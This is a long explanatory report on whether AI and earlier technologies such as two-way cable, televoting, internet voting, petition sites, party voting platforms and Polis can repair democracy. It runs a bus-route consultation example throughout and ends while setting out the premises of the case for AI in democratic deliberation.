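# Techno-solutionism in political reform: can AI fix democracy directly?

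## What does it mean to expect technology to fix democracy?

Techno-solutionism is the belief that the right tool can solve a social or political problem without changing power, incentives or institutions. In political reform, it means expecting software to fix what people dislike about democracy, from consultations that nobody reads to parliaments that voters no longer trust. People nearly always use the term as an accusation. Critics first applied it to claims that the internet would improve democracy, and now apply it to artificial intelligence.

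Discontent with government and the development of large language models (LLMs) lie behind the renewed argument. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes falling trust in government across established and developing democracies, and citizens who see a widening gap between what the public wants and what governments do. LLMs are AI systems that can read, summarise and write text. They learn by predicting missing fragments of text across a vast body of writing, and are then trained further for tasks such as summarising or conversation. The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) point out in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that democratic debate and decision-making both involve producing and understanding language at many stages, so it was natural to ask whether LLMs could help.

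Suppose a city has to redraw its bus network on a fixed budget. It can either run frequent buses along a few main roads, which carries the most passengers, or run less frequent buses across the city so that every housing estate keeps a stop, which matters most to people who are old, disabled or without a car. The council asks the public for its views and receives 20,000 comments.

### The technological fix

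The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). It means solving a social problem with technology, with little or no change in how people behave. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are hard to solve because they arise from many people individually doing something harmful, and the traditional remedy is to persuade or compel them all to stop. A technical problem requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, Weinberg argued, organising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison. He therefore proposed looking for ways to turn social problems into technical ones.

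Weinberg's fullest example was a water shortage in California. A social engineer would ask people to use less water or move somewhere wetter, while a technologist would build nuclear plants to desalinate seawater so that people could keep watering their lawns. Weinberg reasoned the same way about the intra-uterine device, which requires a single decision rather than a daily one like the contraceptive pill, and about safer cars, which protect even bad drivers. He even credited the hydrogen bomb with a partial peace that centuries of moral teaching had failed to bring.

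He was more candid about the limits of technological fixes than his reputation suggests. He wrote that they tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. He conceded that technology would never replace social engineering, but thought it could give social engineers more options and more time. According to Johnston, critics objected to his stronger claim that engineering solutions may be innately superior, even for problems that people regard as political or cultural.

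Weinberg also observed in passing that a neat technical solution helps to focus attention on the problem it solves, a remark that later critics could have used against him. He doubted that anyone would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it.

### What Morozov added

This order, with the solution before the problem, is central to the newer concept of "solutionism". Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, popularised the term with his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He borrowed it from architecture and urban planning, and used it for the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers, or as processes that the right algorithm could optimise.

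A technological fix, in Weinberg's sense, starts from a problem that everyone recognises. Morozov argues that solutionists often try to fix things that aren't problems. Inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity look like defects to an engineer, but in politics they may be "virtues in disguise". Suppose a council takes fourteen months to settle its bus routes. Some of that is plain delay, but residents of an outlying estate use some of it to find out what the council is planning and organise against it. Software that cuts the consultation to two weeks removes both the delay and the residents' time to organise, while a chart of processing times shows only the improvement.

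Morozov also worried that the cheap, immediate results of quick fixes can drain support from reforms that are slower and ask more of people. He made the point more sharply in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, an interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, objecting to apps that regulate users at the expense of laws that regulate industries. Alison Powell's review of his book found it uneven, with the case against solutionism the stronger half. Later writers have questioned whether the concept is fair.

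The best documented example of a problem changing to suit its solution comes from public health. In April 2020 the Dutch government announced a contact tracing app, the Coronamelder, because the municipal health services had too few people to trace the contacts of everyone with COVID-19. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* (Siffels and Sharon, 2024) follows the official documents from that announcement to the end of the year. At first the app was meant to "support" the tracers by relieving them of some of their work. By the time it came out that autumn, its stated purpose no longer included the shortage of tracers, and officials justified it on the grounds that human tracing was too slow and missed too many contacts. Aims can shift for good reasons as officials learn more, but here the aim changed several times while the solution remained a smartphone app. Siffels and Sharon call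 the abandoned shortage an "orphan problem". They object that officials defined the problem without the careful public discussion of alternatives that policy requires, though they accept that somebody always has to define it.

### A working definition of the charge

"Techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" have no settled meanings. *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* (Sætra and Selinger, 2024) tries to define both without their built-in condemnation. It uses "techno-fix" for a technological remedy that leaves social norms alone and needs little political power or economic incentive to change what individuals do. It uses "techno-solutionism" for the more radical project of using technology to remake norms and institutions, such as proposals to replace human decision-making with computer systems. The aim is sound, because a term that already implies condemnation lets critics reject a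 proposal without arguing against it.

The line Sætra and Selinger draw, however, is an awkward fit for democratic reform, where critics usually object to what a proposal leaves untouched. An older usage that they record fits better. In 1963 the historian Daniel Fox described "technocratic solutionism" as the insistence that problems have technical solutions even when they arise from conflicts of ideas, values and interests. Political theorists use the term depoliticisation for this way of presenting a conflict as a neutral or technical matter.

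This report uses its own working definition, which draws on each of these authors. A proposal is techno-solutionist if it meets all three of these conditions: it treats the dysfunction as a technical shortfall, relies on a tool to remove it without changes in power or institutions, and measures success by the tool's output.

Suppose the bus council has ignored its last two consultations, and a company now offers to restore public trust with an LLM that reads every comment. The company's diagnosis is that officials lack the capacity to read them all. Its plan leaves the council as free to ignore the comments as before, and its measure of success is 20,000 comments summarised in an hour. This proposal fully meets the definition. If the council buys the same program but also passes a rule requiring it to answer each main objection in writing before it votes, the proposal no longer meets the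 definition. The reform now deals with uptake, which means whether a public body acts on what citizens said or answers it with reasons. The definition therefore applies to proposals, not to software by itself.

A plan to let an AI choose bus routes is harder to classify because it does shift power to whoever sets the system's goals. It fits the definition when its advocates describe that shift only as an improvement in quality, without mentioning who gains power.

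Techno-optimism is one of three neighbouring ideas often confused with the charge of solutionism. In a review of a book on sustainable development, Marinelli describes it as openness to technology as a way of improving the world, and thinks it encourages solutionism. It can be extreme. *Fixing the earth* discusses a manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen presents unlimited technological progress as the only answer to the climate crisis. But someone who expects a great deal from AI is not a solutionist if they also think councils must give up some power before AI will do any good.

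Technocracy, or rule by experts, is a claim about who should govern, and it does not require any technology. The political scientists Fishkin and Mansbridge describe something close to it in Singapore, where civil servants decide by weighing costs and benefits, and elites set the goals through consultation, with some input from elections. Technocracy does share origins with techno-solutionism. Johnston (2017) traces a common faith in technical over political remedies from Weinberg back to Howard Scott, who led the American movement Technocracy Inc. between the world wars. Scott liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who rode on the open platforms and fell off. Bans and fines did not stop them, so engineers enclosed the cars.

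Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt. A determinist may be gloomy about the result, whereas a solutionist promises a good one. One can also reject determinism and still hope for much from AI. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this when it treats the relationship between AI and democracy as still open.

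### What there is to fix: the basic concepts

Whether a tool can repair democracy depends on what one thinks democracy does. On one view, it is mainly aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences into one result by a rule. For example, residents vote on two bus maps, and the map with more votes wins. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, sets out the theory behind this view, in which the decisive political act is the private, secret vote and the goal is the best compromise between interests that are given in advance and irreducibly opposed.

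On the other view, democracy is mainly about deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before a decision. A commuter who wants the fast main-road service, for example, reconsiders after hearing from a wheelchair user who would lose her only route to the hospital. In *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, the political theorist Landwehr argues that the two sides differ in how they treat preferences. Rational-choice theories explain politics by people pursuing preferences that are fixed before the process starts, while deliberative theories study how preferences form and change. She thinks rational-choice theories pay too little attention to how people come to want things, and deliberative theories tend to treat wants as beliefs that better information would correct. The commuter may understand the wheelchair user perfectly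 and still want the fast bus. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* therefore argues that good discussion should clarify conflicts as well as seek agreement, and that negotiation or a majority vote should settle the conflicts that remain.

Twenty thousand people cannot hold one conversation, so the standard solution is a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot (sortition), that deliberates on a public question. The city might draw 100 residents at random, adjust the draw so that age, income and district match the population, and pay them to spend four weekends on the bus map. One kind of mini-public is the citizens' assembly, which typically has 50 to 200 people, according to Enríquez and colleagues. Another is the deliberative poll, which seldom exceeds a few hundred people, even when well funded, because it needs trained facilitators, careful sampling, rooms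 and payment.

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that political equality, mass participation and real deliberation are hard to achieve together, a problem known as Fishkin's trilemma. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) goes through each pair of these goals, and the bus map illustrates them. A referendum counts everybody equally and lets everybody take part, but one vote among hundreds of thousands gives nobody much reason to study timetables. An open online forum can combine mass participation with deliberation, but people with spare evenings or an organised lobby dominate it. The 100 residents chosen by lot are equal and do deliberate, but everyone else in the city is left out. Much of the hope for AI in democracy is that it could help escape this trilemma, since a machine could in principle carry on or connect thousands of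 conversations at once.

The last concept is legitimacy, the standing of a decision that gives people, including those who lost, reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two senses. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe it is. In the normative sense, its power must be justified, regardless of what people believe. Philosophers disagree over whether that justification lies in a fair procedure, good results or both. Residents of an estate that loses its bus stop could accept the loss because the vote was fair, or because the new map serves the city better. If a computer produced an excellent map by a method that no resident could follow or challenge, they might still accept it for its results, but it would be hard to justify by the fairness of the procedure.

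### From support to replacement

Proposals for AI in democracy differ widely in how much human deliberation they would replace. Some would only support it, some would replace parts of it, and others would replace it altogether.

At the supporting end, an LLM sorts the 20,000 comments into themes and summarises them for the councillors. It might also translate, or help a hesitant resident put an objection into words. People still do the arguing and make the decisions. Enríquez and colleagues defend this supporting role, in which AI would prompt people to reflect, condense what they say and keep the discussion civil without making judgments for them. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) likewise argues that in government, algorithms should assist those who make political decisions, and the people should have the final word.

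In the middle, an AI mediator drafts the compromise. For example, it proposes frequent buses on four main roads and a bookable minibus for the estates, in words that most residents could endorse. The mediator that Tessler and colleagues discuss was built by researchers at Google DeepMind. It writes many candidate statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and returns the winner of that simulated election for people to criticise and vote on. The participants still make the final decision, but the AI does work that a chairperson or the negotiating parties used to do. Further along, a digital representative is an AI model built to predict or express one person's political judgements on that person's behalf. Residents need not turn up, because a model of each of them votes on the map.

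At the far end the AI decides. The council gives it a budget and a goal, and the timetable that comes out takes effect.

Human oversight can vary even there. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) treats automation as a spectrum and gives the example of a crowded hospital where a model classifies a patient as ineligible for emergency care. Under full automation, this classification immediately bars the patient from care. In a more cautious arrangement, a nurse reviews it first. A council that must approve the AI's timetable has a role like the nurse's, and how well it can check the AI depends on whether the councillors have the time and knowledge to reject the timetable.

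*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) grades how far an AI company, or any other single authority, has handed its decisions to a democratic process. Its stages include informing a decision, specifying it and making it binding. These stages can be reversed to measure how much a democracy has handed to a machine. The comment summary informs a decision, the drafted compromise specifies it, and the automatic timetable makes it binding.

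Lazar and Manuali care more about where AI is used than about how much work it does. They would keep LLMs well away from formal democratic decisions but welcome them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. By that standard, even the modest comment summary is a delicate case. Councillors who are about to vote will read it instead of the 20,000 comments, so any objection it omits will not reach them before they vote.

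## What did earlier technologies do for democracy?

Engineers and reformers had been trying to improve democracy with communications technology for half a century before LLMs arrived. They tried cable television, then the web, then voting platforms for political parties. Each time, they generally promised that making participation quicker and easier would lead more citizens to take part, and to greater effect.

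### Cable television and the televote

In December 1977 Warner Cable launched QUBE, a two-way cable television system, in Columbus, Ohio. Subscribers could answer questions on the screen by pressing buttons on a handset, and the studio could count the answers almost at once. A promotional film called QUBE a successor to the "great American town meeting", according to MediaCommons' *Columbus, Ohio and QUBE*.

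The suburb of Upper Arlington tested that idea in the summer of 1978. Its officials had published a long plan for renewing the older part of town and received hardly any replies, so they held a meeting on QUBE. Between 2,000 and 2,500 residents tuned in, according to an Associated Press story kept in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Cable Television in 1979*. Most of those who pressed a button wanted a housing code, but only a minority lived in the district under discussion. A vote on bus routes would have the same problem, since commuters could vote to remove a stop on someone else's estate without being affected themselves.

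By 1980 the company said it did planning work with 11 communities, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *TOMORROW'S TV; A trip to the heartland of future TV*. Viewers used the same buttons to score a boxing match and to choose plays for a local football team. The service cost $11.95 a month, and MediaCommons objects that its subscribers were mostly white, middle-class suburbanites whom the political system already served well.

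QUBE closed in 1984. Its entertainment channels grew into Nickelodeon and MTV. According to Next TV's *Qube Alumni Return and Reminisce*, QUBE's demonstrations of home voting on council business helped its owner win cable franchises in several big cities. That commercial success doesn't show whether home voting benefited Columbus.

A more careful experiment using ordinary telephones began in Hawaii that same summer. Slaton (1990), in *Televote*, describes twelve trials in Hawaii, New Zealand and California between 1978 and 1985. She designed the Hawaii version with the political scientist Ted Becker and defends it, though she is frank about its mistakes. The team rang people at random, gave those who agreed to take part a brochure with background facts, arguments on both sides and a range of options, and asked them to discuss the question with other people before voting.

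The first Hawaii Televote asked whether citizens should be able to propose laws and put them to a popular vote, a question then before the state's constitutional convention. In a newspaper poll six months before the convention, 54 per cent of respondents were unsure or did not answer. Of the 400 Televoters, 86 per cent were in favour, although Slaton admits that the team forgot to include a box for the undecided. More impressively, although about 80 per cent of the Televoters lived on Oahu, the most populous island, 74 per cent wanted to require some signatures from every island so that the larger islands could not force laws on the smaller ones.

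The convention did not adopt the idea. Half the delegates answered a questionnaire afterwards, and 85 per cent of those respondents said the Televote was useful, often because it had reinforced opinions they already held. Later, the mayor of Honolulu cooperated in a Televote on transport and then ignored the result, which did not support his plan. Slaton also reports that the University of Hawaii cut the project's funding after politicians complained about the pressure from the first two Televotes.

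The Televote also produced good evidence that making voting easy is not enough to get a representative response. Only about 15 per cent of the first sample rang in their votes without a reminder, and those who did were disproportionately well-educated white men. The team reached a fair cross-section of the state only by ringing everyone else, often several times. In New Zealand it compared its random sample with 4,018 people who had filled in a ballot printed in newspapers. The newspaper respondents were 69 per cent men, and 42 per cent of them had been to college, compared with 15 per cent of the random sample.

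In *Teledemocracy* (1987), the political scientist Christopher Arterton reviewed 13 projects that used communications technology to carry political information and opinion between citizens and their leaders. He concluded that the technology offered improvements in democracy but no major transformation. Most citizens, "probably around two-thirds, will not participate", he wrote in a passage that The American Prospect quoted in 1992. The writer Tom Forester, in an assessment archived by Elon University, concluded from Arterton's review that the projects had only a marginal effect on participation, chiefly because people bombarded with media messages absorb less and less of them.

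Slaton thought Arterton had judged Televote by the wrong standard. He marked it down for admitting only a random sample, although random sampling was its purpose, and he grouped it with instant phone-in polls that gave people no time to think. Her objection is reasonable because, in the terms of Fishkin's trilemma, Televote gave up mass participation to gain equality and some deliberation, so a low score for mass participation is to be expected. Her reply is weaker against Arterton's other complaint, that officials were supposed to listen but were not required to.

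Older town meetings suggest that convenience was never the main reason people attended. The American Prospect cites Jane Mansbridge's finding that attendance in seventeenth-century Dedham, Massachusetts, typically exceeded 70 per cent. Everyone lived within a mile of the meeting place, latecomers paid fines, and a town crier called at the house of anyone still missing after half an hour. In Sudbury, which had no fines, attendance averaged 46 per cent.

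In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (1984), the political theorist Langdon Winner attacked four assumptions he found in the work of people he called computer romantics: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information therefore makes society more democratic and more equal. He had in mind people like the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who imagined politics as "a giant teleconference" between home computers.

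Winner disagreed with every step of the enthusiasts' argument that computers would make society more democratic. A new library does little for people who cannot read well, and a citizen may understand exactly how a decision went wrong and still have no means of changing it. If few people take part in politics, he wrote, it may be because they have too few chances to influence policy or because the choices are dull, and the remedy is to change those conditions. He expected computers to strengthen organisations that were already strong, because they were best placed to use them. He accepted that a computerised society could become more democratic if people worked deliberately to remove the obstacles, but he objected that the enthusiasts expected this to happen by itself.

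### Internet voting

Internet voting is the clearest test of whether convenience increases participation, because researchers can measure turnout. In March 2015 the London think tank WebRoots Democracy estimated that an online option could add up to 9 million voters in the UK. The country then had about 46 million registered voters, so the forecast implied a rise in turnout of at most nearly 20 percentage points.

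No careful study has found an effect of that size. The best evidence from Canada is *Reducing the Cost of Voting*, in which Goodman and Stokes followed 98 Ontario municipalities through five elections between 2000 and 2014. The municipalities adopted internet voting at different times, so Goodman and Stokes could compare places that had it in a given year with places that did not have it yet. Internet voting raised turnout by 3.5 percentage points on average, and by about 7 points where voters could not already vote by post. Since only 43 per cent of citizens voted in these elections, 3.5 points meant about 8 per cent more voters, enough to change a close result. But Goodman and Stokes observe that even with the larger increase, half of citizens would still not vote.

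In *Internet Voting and Turnout*, Germann and Serdült found that online voting had no effect on turnout in trials in Geneva and Zurich. Federal law limited how many people could vote online, so only some municipalities took part, and the study compared them over time with neighbours that voted on the same referendums but had not joined the trials. Both cantons already posted a ballot to every voter, so voting online saved people little more than a walk to the postbox. Britain, which offers a postal vote to anyone who asks, probably lies somewhere between Geneva and the Ontario towns that had no postal voting.

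Swiss citizens living abroad have more reason to vote online than those at home, because a ballot sent by international post may not arrive in time. When a federal decision unexpectedly suspended internet voting in four of eight cantons, turnout among expatriates registered in those cantons fell by 4.1 to 6.4 percentage points (Germann 2021, *Internet voting increases expatriate voter turnout*). Even with internet voting, expatriate turnout was well below the domestic rate.

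Estonia has gone furthest with online voting, which it has offered since 2005. In its 2023 national election, 51.1 per cent of votes were cast online. Estimates of the effect on turnout are modest. Germann and Serdült cite one study that found an increase of 2.6 percentage points in the 2009 local elections and another that found no effect in the 2007 national election. The higher estimate relied on asking voters whether the online option had made them more likely to vote, and Germann and Serdült doubt that people are good judges of that. The same doubt applies to a poll that WebRoots commissioned after the 2016 EU referendum, which suggested that an online option would have brought out 1.2 million more young voters.

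*The impact of remote Internet voting* (Solvak, Vassil and colleagues, 2026) analysed six Estonian post-election surveys and concluded that internet voting is unlikely to raise turnout substantially. It also found that people who live far from a polling station are much more likely to vote online, an association strong enough to offset low computer skills, less education and old age. These are correlations in self-reported data, and non-voters may exaggerate the journey as an excuse. Still, they suggest that internet voting helps some people who would otherwise find voting a nuisance.

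Ontario's later elections show that turnout depends on much besides internet voting. Median turnout in the province's 34 largest municipalities fell from 36 per cent in 2014 to 28 per cent in 2022, according to Allen's *Voter turnout in Ontario municipal elections* (2026). Turnout fell over those years in Markham, Burlington and Greater Sudbury, all of which had committed to internet voting for 2018, though it might have fallen further without internet voting. In October 2026, Toronto recorded its highest turnout in more than a decade, and the experts in CP24's *Why Toronto's municipal election turnout beat the provincial average* (2026) attributed much of this to a close race for mayor. People seem to vote when they think the result is in doubt, roughly as Winner would have predicted.

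The inflated forecasts did some harm. Goodman and Stokes report that Britain ended its pilots largely because turnout had not risen in all fourteen districts that tried internet voting in 2003, and that disappointing turnout also contributed to cancellations in Norway and Austria. Security was a serious concern too. Internet voting might still have been worth having for expatriates or disabled voters, but it looked like a failure because its advocates had promoted it as a cure for apathy.

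### Petitions and public comments

Signing an online petition takes less effort than voting, and starting one takes little more. On the British site, the government promises to reply to any petition with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2017) tracked about 20,000 petitions on an earlier version of the site. More than 99 per cent fell short of 10,000 signatures, and only 0.1 per cent reached 100,000.

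A low success rate alone doesn't show that a petition system is failing, since thresholds exist to filter petitions and many of those that fail are duplicates or jokes. But it does mean that the ease of starting a petition is a poor guide to whether anyone in government will read it. Even a petition that meets every threshold gets only a response. In 2019, more than 6 million people signed a petition asking the government to cancel Brexit. The government refused, and Parliament debated the petition.

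A government response to a petition still has some value, and the British system has lasted partly because Parliament has a committee for petitions. The American equivalent, We the People, depended on the Obama White House's promise to respond to petitions that passed a signature threshold. No law required the White House to respond, and the site disappeared when the administration changed in January 2021.

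Before an American federal agency makes a rule, the law normally requires it to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant points they raise. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

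Both sides submitted fake comments. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many under the names of real people who had never agreed to them. A 19-year-old college student used software and invented names to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal. This happened before agencies could use LLMs to summarise comments or forgers could use them to vary the wording. The online form had made it easy to comment, and anyone with a script could do so millions of times.

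The FCC repealed the rule anyway. It could do so because the law requires agencies to address the arguments in comments, but not to tally the comments for and against. When opponents sued, a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal in 2019 but sent three issues back because the FCC had not dealt with them properly. One was public safety, which Santa Clara County in California, among others, had raised in its comments. The county's specific objection, which the agency had a duty to answer, had more effect than millions of form letters. But the FCC reconsidered the three issues in 2020 and kept the repeal.

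### Voting platforms inside parties

Political parties can go further than governments, because they can rewrite their own rules. Germany's Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet freedom and entered the Berlin state parliament in 2011, adopted a program called LiquidFeedback that let members propose policies, suggest amendments and vote. Members could also delegate their vote to someone else, for one issue, one subject or everything, and take it back at any time. Delegates could pass on the votes they received, so if Anna delegated to Ben and Ben delegated to Carla, Carla cast three votes. Supporters called this liquid democracy and hoped it would combine the openness of a referendum with the expertise of a parliament, since people could vote on what they understood and hand the rest to someone they trusted.

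Kling, Kunegis and colleagues studied the party's records from 2010 to 2013 in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015). The system had almost 14,000 users, and delegations were concentrated among a small number of "super-voters". In theory these users had a great deal of power, but they seldom used it to overturn a result and mostly voted with the majority. This is only partly reassuring, because other members have reason to court someone who could swing a vote. That person may therefore influence the vote without swinging it, which voting records do not capture.

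Online results never bound the Pirate Party, which still made its policy at in-person conferences. Some members objected that LiquidFeedback recorded how each user voted, which was awkward for a party devoted to privacy, but a secret online ballot is much harder for ordinary members to check. The party won only 2.2 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election, and the platform declined along with it.

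Italy's Five Star Movement formally gave its members more power. From 2016 it used a platform called Rousseau, on which members chose candidates, commented on bills and voted on major decisions. The party acted on these votes. In 2019 about 79 per cent of those voting approved a coalition with the Democratic Party, and the coalition took office. In 2021 about 59 per cent approved joining the government of Mario Draghi, a former central banker. About 75,000 members voted in 2021, whereas the party had won more than 10 million votes at the previous general election.

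The leadership wrote the questions. On the 2021 ballot, it asked members whether they supported a government that would have a powerful new environment ministry and would defend the Movement's main achievements, not simply whether they wanted Draghi as prime minister. The American Prospect had described the danger in 1992, when the presidential candidate Ross Perot proposed national electronic town meetings: "those who determine the agenda set up the outcome." Paolo Gerbaudo, in *The Digital Party* (2019), found that members of such parties nearly always endorsed what their leaders put to them. Members may simply have agreed with leaders they had chosen to follow, but they had few ways to propose a different question.

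A private association led by Davide Casaleggio, son of the Movement's co-founder, ran Rousseau. In 2019 the Italian data protection authority fined it €50,000 for security failings, including poor protection against vote tampering. The Movement and the association disagreed over unpaid fees and control of the membership list, and ended their relationship in 2021. For some time, the Movement, then the largest party in the Italian parliament, could not easily contact its own members without the association's cooperation.

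### vTaiwan and Polis

Advocates of digital democracy cite vTaiwan more often than any other example. Volunteers from the civic technology group g0v started this open consultation process with a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, at the end of 2014. The group had become prominent that spring, when students occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. Tsai asked for a way to discuss new laws with the public, and the volunteers built one from free software, public meetings and a program called Polis.

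Polis participants write short statements and vote on other people's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to each other, which removes much of the incentive to pick fights. The program stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Nobody votes on everything, so it has to estimate the missing votes. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which people differ most, to reduce the table to a flat map. People who vote alike appear close together on the map. The program groups them into clusters, usually between two and five, and lists the statements that best distinguish each cluster from the rest.

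Polis also looks for statements that every group supports. For each statement, it estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees, and multiplies these probabilities together:

consensus score = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2) × …

The probability for a group is (number who agree + 1) divided by (number who voted + 2), so that three early votes in favour do not count as unanimity.

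Suppose 1,000 residents use Polis to discuss the bus map, and it sorts them into 900 commuters and 100 people from the outlying estates. One statement proposes spending the whole budget on the main roads. It gets agreement from 90 per cent of the commuters and 10 per cent of the estate residents, or 82 per cent overall. Another proposes a bookable minibus to the hospital, and 75 per cent of the commuters and 80 per cent of the estate residents agree, or 75.5 per cent overall. A simple count puts the main roads first. Polis instead multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, which gives the main roads a score of about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the minibus about 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the minibus ranks well ahead.

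This is still aggregation, but the rule rewards proposals with support on both sides and prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. It also encourages a kind of deliberation, because people who want a high score have to write something their opponents can accept. However, the rule favours mild statements over hard choices, and it does not settle whether the council should close a particular bus stop. The groups also depend on who takes part, so if nobody from the estates does, there is no estate group for the commuters to win over.

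The best known vTaiwan case concerned Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. In the summer of 2015, taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers spent several weeks writing and voting on statements on Polis. They began in two camps, for and against Uber. As they tried to write statements that would attract the other side, they came to broad agreement on several points, including that the government should create fair rules and that private cars carrying passengers should be registered. Officials then used the agreed points as the agenda for a meeting with Uber, the taxi associations and academics, which was broadcast online.

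In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that could take bookings through an app, largely as the consultation had suggested, but the dispute continued. Uber suspended its service for two months in early 2017 after the government raised fines for unlicensed transport. It returned by working with car rental companies, and in 2019 it fought the government again over this arrangement. The consultation helped the two sides find common ground, but the government and Uber settled their remaining differences outside it.

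Chris Horton reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, about 80 per cent of which had led to some government action. That is a high rate compared with anything else here. However, ministries helped choose the issues, most of which concerned technology, and presumably favoured those they were ready to act on. They were not obliged to act, or even to reply. In the same report, Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped set up the process, compared it to a tiger without teeth.

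Few major issues came to vTaiwan after that. Tsai had left office in 2016, and the process depended on volunteers and on ministries that chose to use it. Much of the activity moved to Join, the government's own platform. Join's software is less inventive, but it has permanent staff, and the responsible ministry must respond to any petition that gets 5,000 signatures.

### Did the cases share a pattern?

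The cases mostly support the suspicion that making participation easier serves people who are already active. QUBE reached suburban subscribers, and the people who called Televote unprompted were mainly educated white men. Goodman and Stokes cite research in which the average internet voter in Ontario was 53, well off, interested in politics and a regular voter. A reform that removes a small obstacle to participation will mostly attract people who were already close to participating.

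But the pattern has exceptions. Swiss expatriates faced a large obstacle to voting, and removing it made a clear difference. Another study that Goodman and Stokes cite found that internet voters in Estonia came to resemble other voters over time, so an early survey can overstate how exclusive a new method will be. Televote got a good cross-section of the public by choosing people at random and contacting them repeatedly, and the bus council could do the same.

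The evidence on a duty to respond is mixed. Hawaii's politicians had no such duty and ignored results they disliked, while vTaiwan faded and Join continued. The FCC had to reconsider three issues because a court could enforce its duty. In Britain, however, 6 million people received a reply, but the policy did not change. A duty to respond forces officials to give reasons, which matters to people who want to challenge a decision, but officials can still disagree. Rousseau's votes had more effect than any of the others, but its members had limited power because the leaders chose the questions, which suggests that control of the agenda matters at least as much as whether the results take effect.

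These cases are famous, which limits what we can infer from them. People remember QUBE and vTaiwan because they were new or made a good story, but overlook council websites that improved consultations and dull successes in running elections, such as Brazil's electronic voting machines. Several things also changed at once in most of the cases. The Pirates' platform declined along with the party, and vTaiwan lost its minister as well as its momentum, so nobody can say how much a duty to respond would have helped. Only the studies of internet voting had a proper comparison group, and they measured turnout, not influence. To find out whether a duty to respond makes the difference, researchers would need to give the same tool to similar councils and require only some of them to respond.

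## What is the case for using AI to repair democracy?

Some of today's advocates of AI worked on earlier experiments. In 2008 Beth Simone Noveck, now a professor at Northeastern University, helped invite Americans to suggest policies for the first hundred days of Barack Obama's presidency. Noveck recalls in *Why the Future of Democracy May Depend on AI* that more than 125,000 people sent in 44,000 ideas, which the team had no way to make sense of. She is sure that some of the ideas were brilliant, but nobody could find them. The case for AI starts from her explanation that the government had no means of listening to people who were willing to speak.

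### The argument in four premises

At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. Democracy fails partly because institutions cannot hear, process or answer what millions of people think.
2. AI removes that limit.
3. Institutions will use what AI allows them to hear.
4. The gain outweighs any new harms.

No advocate sets the argument out in quite this way, and most would qualify at least one premise. The word "partly" makes premise 1 easier to defend, but it also limits the conclusion, since AI would repair only the damage that comes from poor listening. Noveck herself names two other causes, which a program that reads comments would not address. In the podcast *How technology can help save democracy* (West and Noveck, 2026), she complains that most American lawmakers spend two-thirds of their time raising money and that lobbyists have much more influence than ordinary people.

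Still, there is good evidence for premise 1. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders point out that very little information passes between voters and their representatives. A choice between two candidates carries at most one bit of information, so a resident who uses it to vote for lower taxes tells the council nothing about their views on buses.

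In 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests over fuel tax, France's President Macron held a two-month Great National Debate. According to Landemore's *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, it produced about 10,000 local meetings, nearly 19,000 books of grievances and 1.9 million contributions to a government website. Five companies analysed the material, but nobody had worked out how to combine meetings, books and posts into a conclusion. People could not reply to each other on the website, and Landemore says it is unknown whether any official was reading it. A better way to read and combine the contributions would have solved only some of these problems. About 1.5 per cent of the population took part, and few of them were the working-class people from the edges of towns who had started the protests.

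Premise 2 rests mainly on cost. A clerk who spends three minutes on each of the 20,000 bus comments needs 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Enríquez and colleagues point out that when a model sorts comments, moderates a discussion or prompts people to reflect, each extra participant requires computing time instead of staff time. The price of computing for work of the same quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

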